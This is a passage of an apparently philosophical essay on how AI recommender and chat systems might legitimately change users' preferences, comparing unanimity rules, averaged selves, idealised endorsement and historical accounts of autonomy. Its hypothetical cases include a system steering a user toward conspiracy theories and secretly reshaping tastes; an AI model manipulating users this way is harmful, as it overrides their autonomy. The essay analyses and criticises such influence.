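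An experiment on tastes would need to run longer. A podcast service could ask volunteers which subjects they wished they found more interesting and which they would rather not start caring about. For six weeks, it would then heavily recommend to some of them a subject picked at random from one of those lists, while a comparison group got the usual recommendations. Separately, the service would randomly choose half of all the volunteers to hear cheerful stories about people whose tastes had changed without their noticing.

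At the end, the researchers would show each person their old and new ratings of the subject and explain exactly what the service had done. They would ask for the person's opinion of the new interest, and then of how it came about. People in the comparison group would judge a hypothetical version of the same change.

Suppose 80 per cent of people approved of gaining an interest they had wanted, and 75 per cent approved of gaining one they had wanted to avoid. Later approval would then be almost no evidence of whether a person had wanted the change. If the second figure were 30 per cent, it would be considerable evidence. An earlier wish doesn't prove that a change is good, as the example of the cook who came to love peanut butter in her soup shows, but the service's later actions can't have produced that wish.

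The stories would test whether a service can make people more tolerant of being influenced. If people who heard them accepted the secret steering more readily, even though their interest in the subject had changed no more than other people's, then approval of a method could be influenced separately from the taste it produced. The comparison group would show how much more people approve of an interest once they have it. Some of that difference would come from knowing what the subject is like, which is a good reason to approve. The experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of having been won over.

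The researchers would have to include everyone they had assigned to a subject, whether or not their tastes changed. If they questioned only the people who changed, they might select those who are both easily swayed and quick to approve. They would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 per cent approval. They should also ask again several months after the steering stopped, since regret may take time, and compare the answers with the comparison group's, because people's answers vary even without any influence.

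Consent would be the hardest part, because volunteers would have to agree in advance that the service might steer them in ways they wouldn't be told about. Most people who strongly object to secret influence would refuse, so the experiment would probably overstate how readily the public approves of it.

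## Consulting several selves at once

Even a good experiment on approval would not settle which self's approval should count. The tests so far have relied on one self. Deferring to the earlier self can keep a person in bad habits, while the later self may approve only because the system has won him over. A designer could instead consult several selves and either require them all to agree or average their views.

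### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a strict rule of agreement. They write the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a policy π as

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

which is the average total score he would give to everything that happens under π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ,

where π₀ is the inaction policy. A self is reachable if it has some chance of existing under at least one policy, including inaction. So everyone the person might become, with or without the system's influence, must rate the policy at least as highly as being left alone.

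Inaction always passes this test, so the designer also needs a way to pick a better policy when one exists. Carroll and colleagues add Pareto efficiency, a standard idea from economics, which rules out a policy if another passing policy would be better for at least one self and worse for none. They call the combined rule ParetoUD.

Suppose both Bobs score inaction (being left alone) at 0. Natural Bob gives a plan −100 for each step of conspiracy theories, so he vetoes every plan that contains any, and only inaction passes. Influenced Bob would prefer something else, but he can only veto policies that are worse for him than inaction, so he can't veto inaction itself.

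This answers the circularity problem in Bob's case. The system gains nothing by converting him, because natural Bob keeps his veto even when he no longer exists. The rule also avoids the lock-in that prior endorsement allowed. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when he first uses the system, he would return to his natural state if the system did nothing, so natural Bob is reachable and can still object.

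That protection works only if Bob can change back. If he would stay influenced whatever the system did, influenced Bob would be the only reachable self, and he would approve of conspiracy theories at every step. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer could add unreachable selves to the list, which makes the test harder to pass. Adding Bob as he once was would restore the veto, but the designer would need a reason to think the earlier Bob's view still matters.

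### A change that passes

The rule still allows some real changes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI can persuade Taylor to do either. The table adds invented scores and a weaker option, sending brochures about both jobs.

| | Do nothing | Send brochures | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
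| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The three selves disagree about which option is best, but they all rate doing nothing lowest, so every other option is unambiguously desirable. Pareto efficiency rules out the brochures, because all three selves would prefer either kind of encouragement to them. The AI is still allowed to turn Taylor into a cook or a teacher, either of whom would have different preferences from the original Taylor.

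The rule never compares one self's scores with another's. If the cook's scores were a thousand times larger, the result would be the same.

It also doesn't say which career to encourage. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily and leave finding a fairer method to later work. A company paid by a catering college could therefore encourage cooking every time and still comply. Flipping a coin would prevent this and also be Pareto efficient, but few people would want to choose a career that way.

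### Why the rule blocks so much

Suppose the AI could also turn Taylor into a cynic who resents any career advice and scores all of it at −1. The cynic would veto the brochures and both kinds of encouragement, even if the AI would never create him. Since one possible self can block an action, however unlikely that self is, the rule may allow a system to do less if it has more ways of changing people. Designers can remove the cynic's veto by removing the system's ability to create him.

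The rule also gives vetoes to selves whose judgement many people would distrust. Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, could block a therapy chatbot from questioning them. If the football fan would drift into betting when left alone and then prefer to keep betting, his betting self could veto an attempt to interest him in clocks.

Carroll and colleagues apply the rule to five toy examples, and in four of them it recommends inaction. Inaction keeps Derek from becoming an unhappy poet, as he would have if the system had followed either his original ambition or the drift forecast, but it also leaves Diana sedentary. The researchers concede that the rule is overly conservative and doubt that designers would want to use it in practice.

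They reply that if a system can do nothing that every self would accept, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. That is a fair challenge to a company planning Bob's feed. It is less convincing for a therapy chatbot, since Charlie would keep his unhealthy patterns of thought if nobody built it. An objection from one unlikely version of one patient seems a poor reason to deny the chatbot to everyone.

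### When every self agrees and the change still looks wrong

Unanimity can also allow too much. Richard Pettigrew, in Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post, considers allowing a nudge only if the person would approve of it both before and after. He then describes a case where this fails. A man values being a parent slightly more than staying child-free, and he values both highly. If he became a parent, he would value parenthood much less than he does now, but he would value the child-free life even less. If he stayed child-free, his values wouldn't change. With invented numbers, his scores might be:

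| | Parenthood | Child-free life |
|---|---|---|
| As he is now | 10 | 9 |
| As a parent | 2 | 1 |

His present and future selves both prefer parenthood, so a nudge towards it passes a test that requires both to approve. But the nudge would take him from a life he now values at 9 to one he will value at 2, and Pettigrew thinks this is wrong.

One of Carroll and colleagues' own examples has the same structure. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims to. An AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He originally scored drinking one unit at −1, but once he is anxious he scores drinking two at −5. ParetoUD still recommends making him anxious, because every version of him prefers two units to one. The anxiety lowers all of the anxious man's scores together, so this loss doesn't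 affect how he compares his options. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

A rule based only on how each self compares the options can't detect that a change has made the user worse off overall. To detect that, the designer has to compare the scores of different selves.

### Averaging the selves

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) favours treating a person as a group of selves who exist at different times. On this view, whichever self is deciding should act for the whole group. He developed the idea for large personal decisions. In a 2023 paper with the same title as the blog post, he drew on it to look for a better test of nudges than whether they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". He worries that this test faces the circularity problem, since a parent whom the government had manipulated into adopting a child would be glad of it afterwards.

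Applied to a nudge, the method works as follows:

1. List the options and the ways that each might turn out.
2. For each outcome, list the person's past selves, his present self, and the future selves who would exist if it happened.
3. Find how much each of these selves values the outcome, and take a weighted average. This is the outcome's aggregate utility: AU(o) = Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(o), where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.
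4. Average over each option's possible outcomes according to how likely they are, and allow the nudge if it leads towards the option with the highest result.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew requires the description of an outcome to include everything that any of the selves cares about. Otherwise, the answer could depend on how finely someone divided up the outcomes. For the woman who dislikes mushrooms, the description would have to include whether the recipe service influenced her secretly. The method can therefore consider how a change came about, provided that one of her selves cares about that.

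Pettigrew takes the probabilities in the last step from the person's current beliefs. This is reasonable when someone is making his own decision. But a user may have no idea how a feed will change him, so a designer would need to take the probabilities from a preference-dynamics model instead.

In the parenthood case, equal weights give parenthood an aggregate utility of 6, the average of 10 and 2. The child-free life gets 9, because he would go on valuing it that much. The method therefore rules out the nudge, even though both selves would approve of it. Parenthood scores higher only if the future parent's view gets less than an eighth of the weight.

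Now let w be the weight on influenced Bob, with the rest on natural Bob. Three steps of conspiracy theories have an aggregate utility of

−300(1 − w) + 300w = 600w − 300,

and being left alone has 0. Influence wins when w is greater than one half. At 0.4 it scores −60 and at 0.6 it scores +60, so a small change in the weights reverses the verdict.

### Which selves get to judge an option

The average avoids unhappy parenthood because the unhappy parent helps to judge only the outcome in which he exists. This rule can also produce a strange result. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. If the system influenced him, he would score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. But with equal weights, influencing him has an aggregate utility of 10, the average of 0 and 20, while leaving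 him alone has 5, because only the original self exists in that outcome.

Carroll and colleagues use this example against a different objective, which adds up a person's reactions as they occur. They argue that when all of a person's selves agree, the system should respect that shared judgement. Pettigrew's average has the same problem, because it would let a system override both selves when one of them gives higher scores to everything.

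A designer could prevent this by having the same selves judge every option with the same weights. Any option that every self prefers would then have the highest average score. But this brings back the unhappy parent, since parenthood now scores 6 and the child-free life scores 5. Always following unanimous selves doesn't avoid both results, and neither does always favouring the life that its occupant would score more highly. Someone who rejects both results has to explain why a fall from 9 to 2 justifies overruling a person's selves but a rise from 5 to 20 doesn't. They could answer that protecting someone from misery matters more than making him easier to please, but neither rule contains that moral principle.

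The choice of which outcomes a self judges can matter even when the selves disagree. In Carroll and colleagues' numbers for a single step, energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. The nudge wins when her weight exceeds 0.55 if she judges only the outcome in which she exists, but the threshold falls to about 0.35 if she also judges the outcome in which Diana stays on the sofa.

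### Setting the weights

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post for Open for Debate, Pettigrew gives some reasons for setting the weights. A person's decisions affect their future selves, so they owe those selves some weight. They may also owe some to past selves whose sacrifices put them where they are. They are allowed to give their present self slightly more weight than the others. Pettigrew compares giving weight to other selves to voting for a policy that is bad for oneself because it is good for others. He accepts that these reasons leave a wide range of permissible weights.

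That freedom is easier to accept when a person is deciding about his own life. A company that sets the weights for its users could choose ones that favour the changes it profits from. Asking Bob to choose the weights doesn't help, because natural Bob would presumably set w at 0 and influenced Bob would set it at 1.

It is also doubtful that anyone owes much to a self he could choose not to create. A man who will have a later self whatever he does has reason to consider that self's interests. But influenced Bob will exist only if the system converts Bob, and nobody wrongs influenced Bob by leaving natural Bob alone. Yet the conversion scores well because influenced Bob approves of it.

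Weighting each self by how long it lasts restores the system's incentive to convert Bob early and keep him converted, though it may seem more neutral. Over three steps of constant conspiracy theories, natural Bob is present for the first and influenced Bob for the other two. Influenced Bob therefore gets a weight of two thirds, and the aggregate utility is +100. Adding up Bob's reactions as they occurred gave the same total, and the two totals match for any number of steps.

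### Comparing one self's scores with another's

Even with agreed weights, the average makes sense only if a score of 100 means the same thing to both Bobs. Multiplying all of influenced Bob's scores by ten wouldn't change which policies he prefers, so we can't tell from his choices which set of numbers is right. But it would lower the threshold for influencing him from one half to one eleventh.

Letting different selves judge different outcomes creates a further problem. Suppose influenced Bob adds 200 to each of his scores per step, so that conspiracy theories are worth 300 and being left alone is worth 200, but he still prefers conspiracy theories by the same margin. The threshold stays at one half if both Bobs judge both options, but falls to one quarter if influenced Bob judges only the outcome in which he exists. Pettigrew's version therefore requires a designer to know how well each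 self's life is going by a common standard, as well as how strongly each self prefers one option to another.

Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons are meaningful, and try not to take a side. People do seem to make rough ones. A woman can say that she cared more about politics at twenty than at fifty, and others will understand her. Rough comparisons may sometimes be enough. If influenced Bob's scores should be anywhere from half to double their stated size, the threshold lies between one third and two thirds, and the verdict is clear for any weight outside that range.

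The scores are harder to measure if the selves know how the designer will use them. At equal weights, natural Bob could block the conspiracy theories by reporting −200 per step instead of −100. Influenced Bob could reply with +300, and Carroll and colleagues note that this contest has no natural end. Capping the scores would stop the escalation, but both Bobs would then report the most extreme score allowed, and the designer would learn nothing about how strongly either felt.

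### What each rule has to know

Both rules require a model of how the person could change. Both require more than a drift forecast in some respects, but unanimity requires less in others.

| | Drift forecast | Unanimity | Pettigrew's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selves who could arise if the system does nothing | How likely each is | Only which are possible | How likely each is |
| Selves the system could create | Not needed | Only which are possible | How likely each is under each option |
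| What the selves think of the options | Not needed | Each self's own scores | Scores on a common scale, and weights |

Unanimity requires knowing which selves could exist under every policy the system could follow, but not which self is most likely or when it would appear. A drift forecast covers only inaction, and neither kind of knowledge includes the other. Someone with a perfect drift forecast for Bob knows that he would remain natural Bob if left alone, but doesn't know that influenced Bob is possible. Someone who knows only that both Bobs are possible can apply the veto rule without knowing which of them would exist if the system did nothing.

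Unanimity requires more forecasting when preferences affect events. Each self needs to know what inaction would lead to before scoring it. For Taylor, that means predicting that an undecided person will stay stuck, which is partly a prediction about what Taylor will want. If the selves also score changes in preference directly, as the extra term for meta-preferences allows, unanimity requires a full forecast of how the person's preferences would drift under inaction, as well as the list of possible selves.

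The list of possible selves is also hard to complete. Even if nobody in a company's data has become a cynic, somebody still could. Leaving out a self who would object may allow a harmful change, but including every conceivable self will block almost every change. In practice, a designer would probably ignore selves below some threshold of likelihood, and would then have to estimate the probabilities that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

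Pettigrew's average requires more information than a drift forecast whenever doing nothing is one of the options. It requires a drift forecast for doing nothing, a similar forecast for every other option, and the scores of all the future selves involved. At most one of those futures will happen, so some of the scores belong to selves who will never exist and can't be asked. If the same selves judged every option, the designer wouldn't need to know how likely each self is, but would still need their scores on a common scale.

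Carroll and colleagues suggest a way to learn about selves who don't exist yet. If different people can share a cognitive state, a designer could ask someone who already loves clock films to speak for the man who might come to love them. A survey of sufficiently varied people might supply most of the scores needed to check for unanimity. To learn how likely each change is, researchers would also have to follow people over time and assume that preferences change in the same way across people.

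A stand-in may still be a poor guide. Someone who has loved antique clocks since childhood hasn't given up football for them, so they might not share the regrets of someone who has. For new kinds of influence, such as years of daily conversation with an AI companion, there may not yet be anyone suitable to ask.

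## Idealised reflection and the history of an endorsement

Consulting more selves doesn't make any of them a better judge. Charlie still votes from within his unhealthy patterns of thought, and influenced Bob still votes as a believer. A designer could instead count a person's approval only if he would still approve with more information and more time to think, or only if he came to approve in an acceptable way.

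### What a better-informed person would want

Idealised endorsement is what someone would endorse if they were informed, reflective and free of certain distortions. Philosophers developed the idea to explain what makes things right or good. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all vividly, has no stake in the matter and is consistent. But the observer is the same for everyone and has no personal attachments, such as a love of football or clocks.

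In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton argues that what is good for a person is what a version of him with full information and no errors of reasoning would want him to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised version, would want him to want clear liquids instead.

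Lonnie-Plus is advising someone in Lonnie's position, so he needn't be thirsty himself. Similarly, a perfectly motivated Diana wouldn't need nudges herself, but she might still want tired Diana to get one.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis defines value in terms of meta-preferences. To value something, he argues, is to desire to desire it, and a thing is valuable if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. The teenager who wishes he liked his friends' favourite band would have to imagine vividly what liking it would involve, and he might then lose the wish.

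Eliezer Yudkowsky brought idealisation into AI alignment with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, someone wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky recognised that most cases are harder. He used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's idealised wishes are, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now.

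Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that this treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must infer from their behaviour. They would prefer that people state what they care about, so that others can inspect the result.

### Which Bob to idealise

Idealisation must start from a particular cognitive state. Let I(θ) be the state that a person in cognitive state θ would reach with the required information and reflection. Bob then has two idealised versions, I(natural) and I(influenced), and the designer can ask each of them about the conspiracy videos.

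Suppose influenced Bob approves of the videos only because he thinks they are true. If they are false, and he would believe good evidence of that, both idealised Bobs will reject them. This would solve the circularity problem in his case, because his verdict would no longer depend on whether the system had influenced him.

Tastes are less likely to converge. The man who loves clock films and his earlier self, who preferred football, could both learn everything there is to know about football, clocks and the recommender's business model without either changing his preference. The designer would still have to choose between the earlier and later selves, though both would be better informed.

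The verdict also depends on which distortions the designer removes. If the designer counts tiredness as a distortion, idealised Diana is well rested and probably welcomes the nudge. But if the designer treats it as just part of her life, she is still tired and may want to lie on her sofa even though she knows all about the benefits of exercise.

### Three doubts about ideal judges

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be fully informed about different lives, because comparing them requires knowing what each is like from the inside. Some Amish people have never known another way of life, and that is part of what their lives are like. A judge who has experienced other ways of life can't know what that is like. The judge could perhaps live one life, forget it, live the next, and finally remember them all, but Sobel sees little reason to trust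 the reactions of someone who had done this.

This is a serious problem for a theory about whole lives. It matters less for clock films, where the man needs only the facts that might change his mind. But someone still has to decide which facts those are, and a company might leave out how much it earns from his new hobby.

Connie Rosati worries in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that all this information would change the judge's personality. Lonnie-Plus might be as much a stranger to Lonnie as influenced Bob is to natural Bob, and Lonnie would have no obvious reason to defer to him. In a later paper, Rosati proposed that an idealised judgement should count only if the actual person, thinking clearly by ordinary standards, would care about it.

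A service could put this into practice by letting users choose their own ideal judge. A user might trust what he would think after a month away from the service, having heard from people who left it. The judge's standards would then not be foreign to him, but he would choose the judge using his present preferences. If the service had already made him impatient with critics, that could influence his choice.

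David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises the more basic question of why someone who thinks that approval makes a thing good should prefer informed approval to ordinary approval. We trust a thermometer more in good conditions because they help it register a temperature that doesn't depend on the reading. Someone who holds this view of approval can't use the same reasoning, because on that view a thing isn't good independently of being approved.

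Sobel, although a critic of full-information accounts, answered Enoch's objection in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) by arguing that we want a person's reaction to the option as it really is. The cook who was revolted by the idea of peanut butter in her soup was reacting to a flavour she had imagined. Sobel's answer is a good reason to supply information, but a weaker reason to make the judge calmer or more patient than the person is. A designer can avoid Enoch's objection by treating approval only as evidence of what is good for someone, but then needs another account of what is good for them.

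### Predicting a judgement that nobody gives

Suppose a designer accepts all this and builds a system that changes people only in ways they would endorse if idealised. The system has to predict that hypothetical judgement. It still has to predict what the change will do, since an informed judge would need to know that, but it doesn't have to compare the change with a drift forecast.

A company can test a drift forecast by withholding its recommendations from a random group of users and checking whether their tastes change as predicted. It cannot test a prediction of users' idealised judgement this way, because nobody is ever fully informed.

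The company could partly test the prediction. It could randomly divide users whose tastes have changed into three groups, telling the first nothing, giving the second a page of explanation, and giving the third a long explanation and a week to think. If approval in the three groups is 70, 52 and 50 per cent, opinion seems to be settling around 50, which is some evidence for a system's prediction of that figure. A further fact could still change opinion again.

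The order in which people learn the facts could also matter. If 35 per cent approve when they learn about the company's profits first, and 55 per cent when they learn about them last, it is unclear which result counts as what they would think if informed. Yudkowsky's spread is large in cases like this, and a better prediction wouldn't help.

Hypothetical judgements are also risky because a system can use them to dismiss real ones. A user who objects to what a service has done to him is giving evidence against it. But a service that predicts he would approve if he understood can treat his objection as ignorance. Isaiah Berlin gave a political version of this warning in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), where he wrote that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore people's actual wishes, or bully them, in the name of those selves.

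One safeguard would be to require the user's actual consent and also have the system hold back when it predicted that he would object if he knew more. A wrong prediction could then deprive him of a change he wanted, but couldn't impose one he had refused. Charlie would still be free to turn down the help he came for, which some designers would consider too serious a drawback.

### What AI developers ask of their models

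AI companies have begun to use this kind of language. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It says that Claude should not encourage excessive reliance on itself, but that reliance is acceptable if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user may want working code without wanting to learn how to write it.

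They treat the case differently if the person has said he wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in his interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources.

Claude therefore has to predict the person's reflective judgement during the conversation, often from a few messages. The passage doesn't specify how much the person reflects, or whether they do so before or after coming to rely on Claude. Suppose a student wanted to write well, but after two years of using Claude for her essays, she no longer cares about writing. If she reflected at length now, she might endorse her reliance, though it would have horrified her at the start.

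The passage also mentions the person's interests, which can conflict with what he endorses. A lonely man might think carefully and conclude that he would rather talk to Claude every evening than to anyone else. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to impose its own idea of what is good for him. They suggest that it draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom, in which flattery and encouraging isolation are generally seen as harmful, and moralising as disrespectful. Claude therefore has to consider more than the man's own reflection.

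OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives the user more of a final say. The assistant may push back politely against a request that goes against the user's best interests "as reasonably inferred from the context", but it must respect the user's decision. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, it should also assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. This is a mild form of idealisation, though it starts from a general picture of people rather than the particular user. The assumption must never override explicit or implicit instructions from users, developers or OpenAI.

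An instruction is a poor safeguard if the assistant has helped to produce the wish behind it. OpenAI addresses some of that risk separately by committing not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or undermining human autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This requires someone to decide which time is beneficial, and a user who has grown very fond of the service might judge all their time on it to be beneficial.

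According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, outside clinicians helped OpenAI define unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond to it. Clinicians might call the lonely man's attachment unhealthy even though he endorses it. They have one advantage over him in judging it, because their views haven't been shaped by spending every evening with the chatbot.

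### How the approval came about

An idealised judge treats how a person came to hold their values as just one more fact to consider. Alfred Mele argues in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that this history matters more than that. He describes Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has gradually come to value her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. The dean has brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she reflects on her values, fully approves of them.

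A test based only on the two women's present attitudes must give the same result for both. Mele thinks that Ann's values are her own and that Beth's, at least for now, are not, so the difference must lie in how each woman acquired her values. The test therefore needs a historical condition, a requirement on how someone formed an endorsement rather than on what they endorse.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposes a historical test for whether a desire is a person's own. It is his own if he didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if he had been paying attention. His lack of resistance must not come from something that impairs his ability to reflect, and his reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman later revised the main condition to require that the person would not feel alienated from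 the desire if he reflected on how it arose.

Mele's own condition looks at what the process did to the person's control over his mind. Roughly, he says that someone is compelled to have a value if

- it arose in a way that bypassed his capacities for controlling his mental life;
- he is practically unable to get rid of it as a result;
- he didn't arrange the bypassing himself; and
- he has no attitudes, past or present, that would support his identifying with it, leaving aside any that someone instilled in the same way.

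The condition about arranging it himself makes room for the person who pays a hypnotist to make him like mushrooms.

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann applies similar ideas to AI. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She makes the same argument in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. The cooking robot prevented a legitimate change when it blocked a player from discovering that she liked onions.

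Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by its process, not by whether the new values are good. Her provisional criterion is how far the person determined the change himself, including whether he could slow, stop or redirect it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. One has an inkling that jazz is worth appreciating and spends weeks listening closely. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. A third has no view of jazz until a recommender system fills his feed with it.

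Ammann considers the listener's change legitimate and the cult member's illegitimate. The recommender case is mixed. Nobody coerced the user, but he didn't set out to change, the platform has commercial aims, and its design may encourage compulsive use. The man with the clock films is in much the same position, so by Ammann's criterion the legitimacy of his change is a matter of degree.

### An app, an apprenticeship and an upbringing

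In practice, a case can meet some of these conditions and not others. Suppose a language app slips nationalist slogans into its exercises. After a year, one learner has come to share the politics of the slogans, and when he finds out how this happened, he doesn't mind.

A woman apprentices herself to a violin maker and is free to leave at any time. The slow work bores her at first, but she hopes to come to love it, and eventually she does.

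A final example is a woman whose parents raised her very strictly and taught her that good daughters are grateful for strictness. At thirty, she understands exactly what they did and is grateful.

| | Language app | Violin maker | Strict parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the person have resisted the process? (Christman, 1991) | Probably, if he had noticed it | No | Perhaps not, but the upbringing may have impaired her reflection |
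| Did it bypass the person's control and leave a value he or she can't shed? (Mele) | It bypassed his control, but he may be able to shed the value | No | Unclear, since a small child has little control to bypass |
| Could the person steer or stop it? (Ammann) | No | Yes | Hardly, like most children |

The violin maker probably influences his apprentice far more than the app influences the learner, since she works with him all day for years. Yet he does better on all three conditions. Using these conditions therefore has an advantage over penalising departures from a drift forecast, which would count heavily against the apprenticeship.

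The verdict on the app depends on how Christman's test is worded. Under his earlier version, we imagine the learner noticing the slogans as they appeared, when he still had his old politics, and he would probably have deleted the app. Under the later version, we ask whether he feels alienated now, and he doesn't. The earlier wording works better here because it in effect relies on his judgement from before the change. Beth's case raises the same difficulty. She now values productivity so highly that she may be glad of the brainwashing, and Christman would then have to show that it impaired her ability to reflect.

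The app's influence may be acceptable under Mele's condition for another reason. If the learner could drop his new politics after a few conversations with friends, he isn't practically unable to shed them. Most of a recommender's effects on taste are probably this easy to reverse. Someone who objects to secret influence even when it is easy to undo needs a stricter condition.

Ammann's criterion is stricter, and designers can partly check it from records, without predicting anyone's preferences. The records can show whether the service told users what it was doing, whether it gave them a way to stop, and whether stopping worked. But a way to stop protects only someone who might want to use it, and Influenced Bob could have one and never use it.

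The criterion can also be too strict. Some treatments for depression change what a person cares about and are dangerous to stop suddenly. A patient might welcome the treatment both before and after, even though he couldn't safely stop partway through. It seems reasonable to count his informed decision to begin as self-determination, but a company could stretch the same reasoning to cover a user who only ticked a consent box.

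### When someone has taught the standard too

The grateful daughter is the hardest of these cases. Christman would ask whether her upbringing impaired her ability to reflect. If she answers this herself, she will use standards her parents gave her. A psychologist could answer correctly, but then the test would no longer rest on her endorsement alone.

Mele's condition offers a partial answer because it sets aside supporting attitudes that someone instilled in a person in the same objectionable way. But we then have to examine how that person acquired her remaining attitudes. This is a historical version of the regress that threatens higher-order preferences. It leads back to early childhood, when other people teach all of us things we are too young to assess. If that disqualified a person's approval, nobody's approval would count.

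People can judge an AI system by standards that other influences have shaped, as long as the system itself didn't supply them. The woman who disliked mushrooms may have learned her dislike of secrecy from her parents, but she didn't learn it from a recipe service she joined three weeks ago, so she can use it to judge the service. The service's records would show whether it had since sent her anything likely to change her view of secrecy, such as cheerful stories about people who were influenced without noticing.

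This works for an adult using a new service. It wouldn't work for someone who has had the same AI tutor since the age of five, because the tutor may have taught her what good teaching is, and she has no earlier standards to judge the tutor by. The obvious alternative is to ask people whom the tutor didn't teach.

### Asking other people whether a change was wise

Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute have tried a method, moral graph elicitation, that could supply such judges. They collect people's values and then ask other people which are wiser. They designed the method to produce a target for training AI models, not to judge changes that an AI has caused. But its central question is whether someone who moves from one value to another has gained wisdom, which is close to what a designer would want to know about Bob.

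They recruited 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and the third was about the weapons the January 6th rioters used.

GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about their own choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarised the answers in a "values card", which lists the things a person attends to when acting on that value. The card leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, for example, it would include whether the place suits an intimate conversation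 but not whether it is open. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in some context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because it balances B against other things that matter. The researchers built the moral graph by adding an arrow from the old value to the new one wherever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser.

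To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. One arrow leads to A and one to D, so counting arrows would give a tie. With PageRank's usual settings, B scores 0.18, A 0.34 and D 0.47. D scores higher than A because its arrow comes from A, which scores higher than B.

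The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented. After seeing one value that others had judged wiser than their own and one that others had judged less wise, 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. On the abortion question, a value common among women who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is limited but interesting evidence that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance.

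### Whether outside judges escape the circle

For a single user, they largely do. If a chatbot has made one man a conspiracy theorist, it hasn't thereby changed the 500 strangers who judge whether he became wiser. Their verdict could also settle Bob's case, which the two Bobs' scores can't.

That verdict has its own weaknesses. Five hundred people read three stories each, so they made at most 1,500 judgements. Even if every judgement had concerned one of the 100 moves that entered the graph, each move would have averaged 15, so some majorities may have been eight to seven. The high approval figures are also a kind of later endorsement, because GPT-4 had just spent about a quarter of an hour helping participants work out what they valued. Many said that they came away with a clearer idea of it.

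GPT-4 also wrote the stories, following instructions to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts of how people's values changed. Researchers could also test the effect of the stories by writing equally persuasive ones in both directions. If 70 per cent of readers thought a person became wiser by moving from A to B, and 65 per cent thought the same about a move from B to A, the votes would mostly reflect the storytelling. The near absence of cycles wouldn't reveal this problem if GPT-4 tended to write stories in only one direction.

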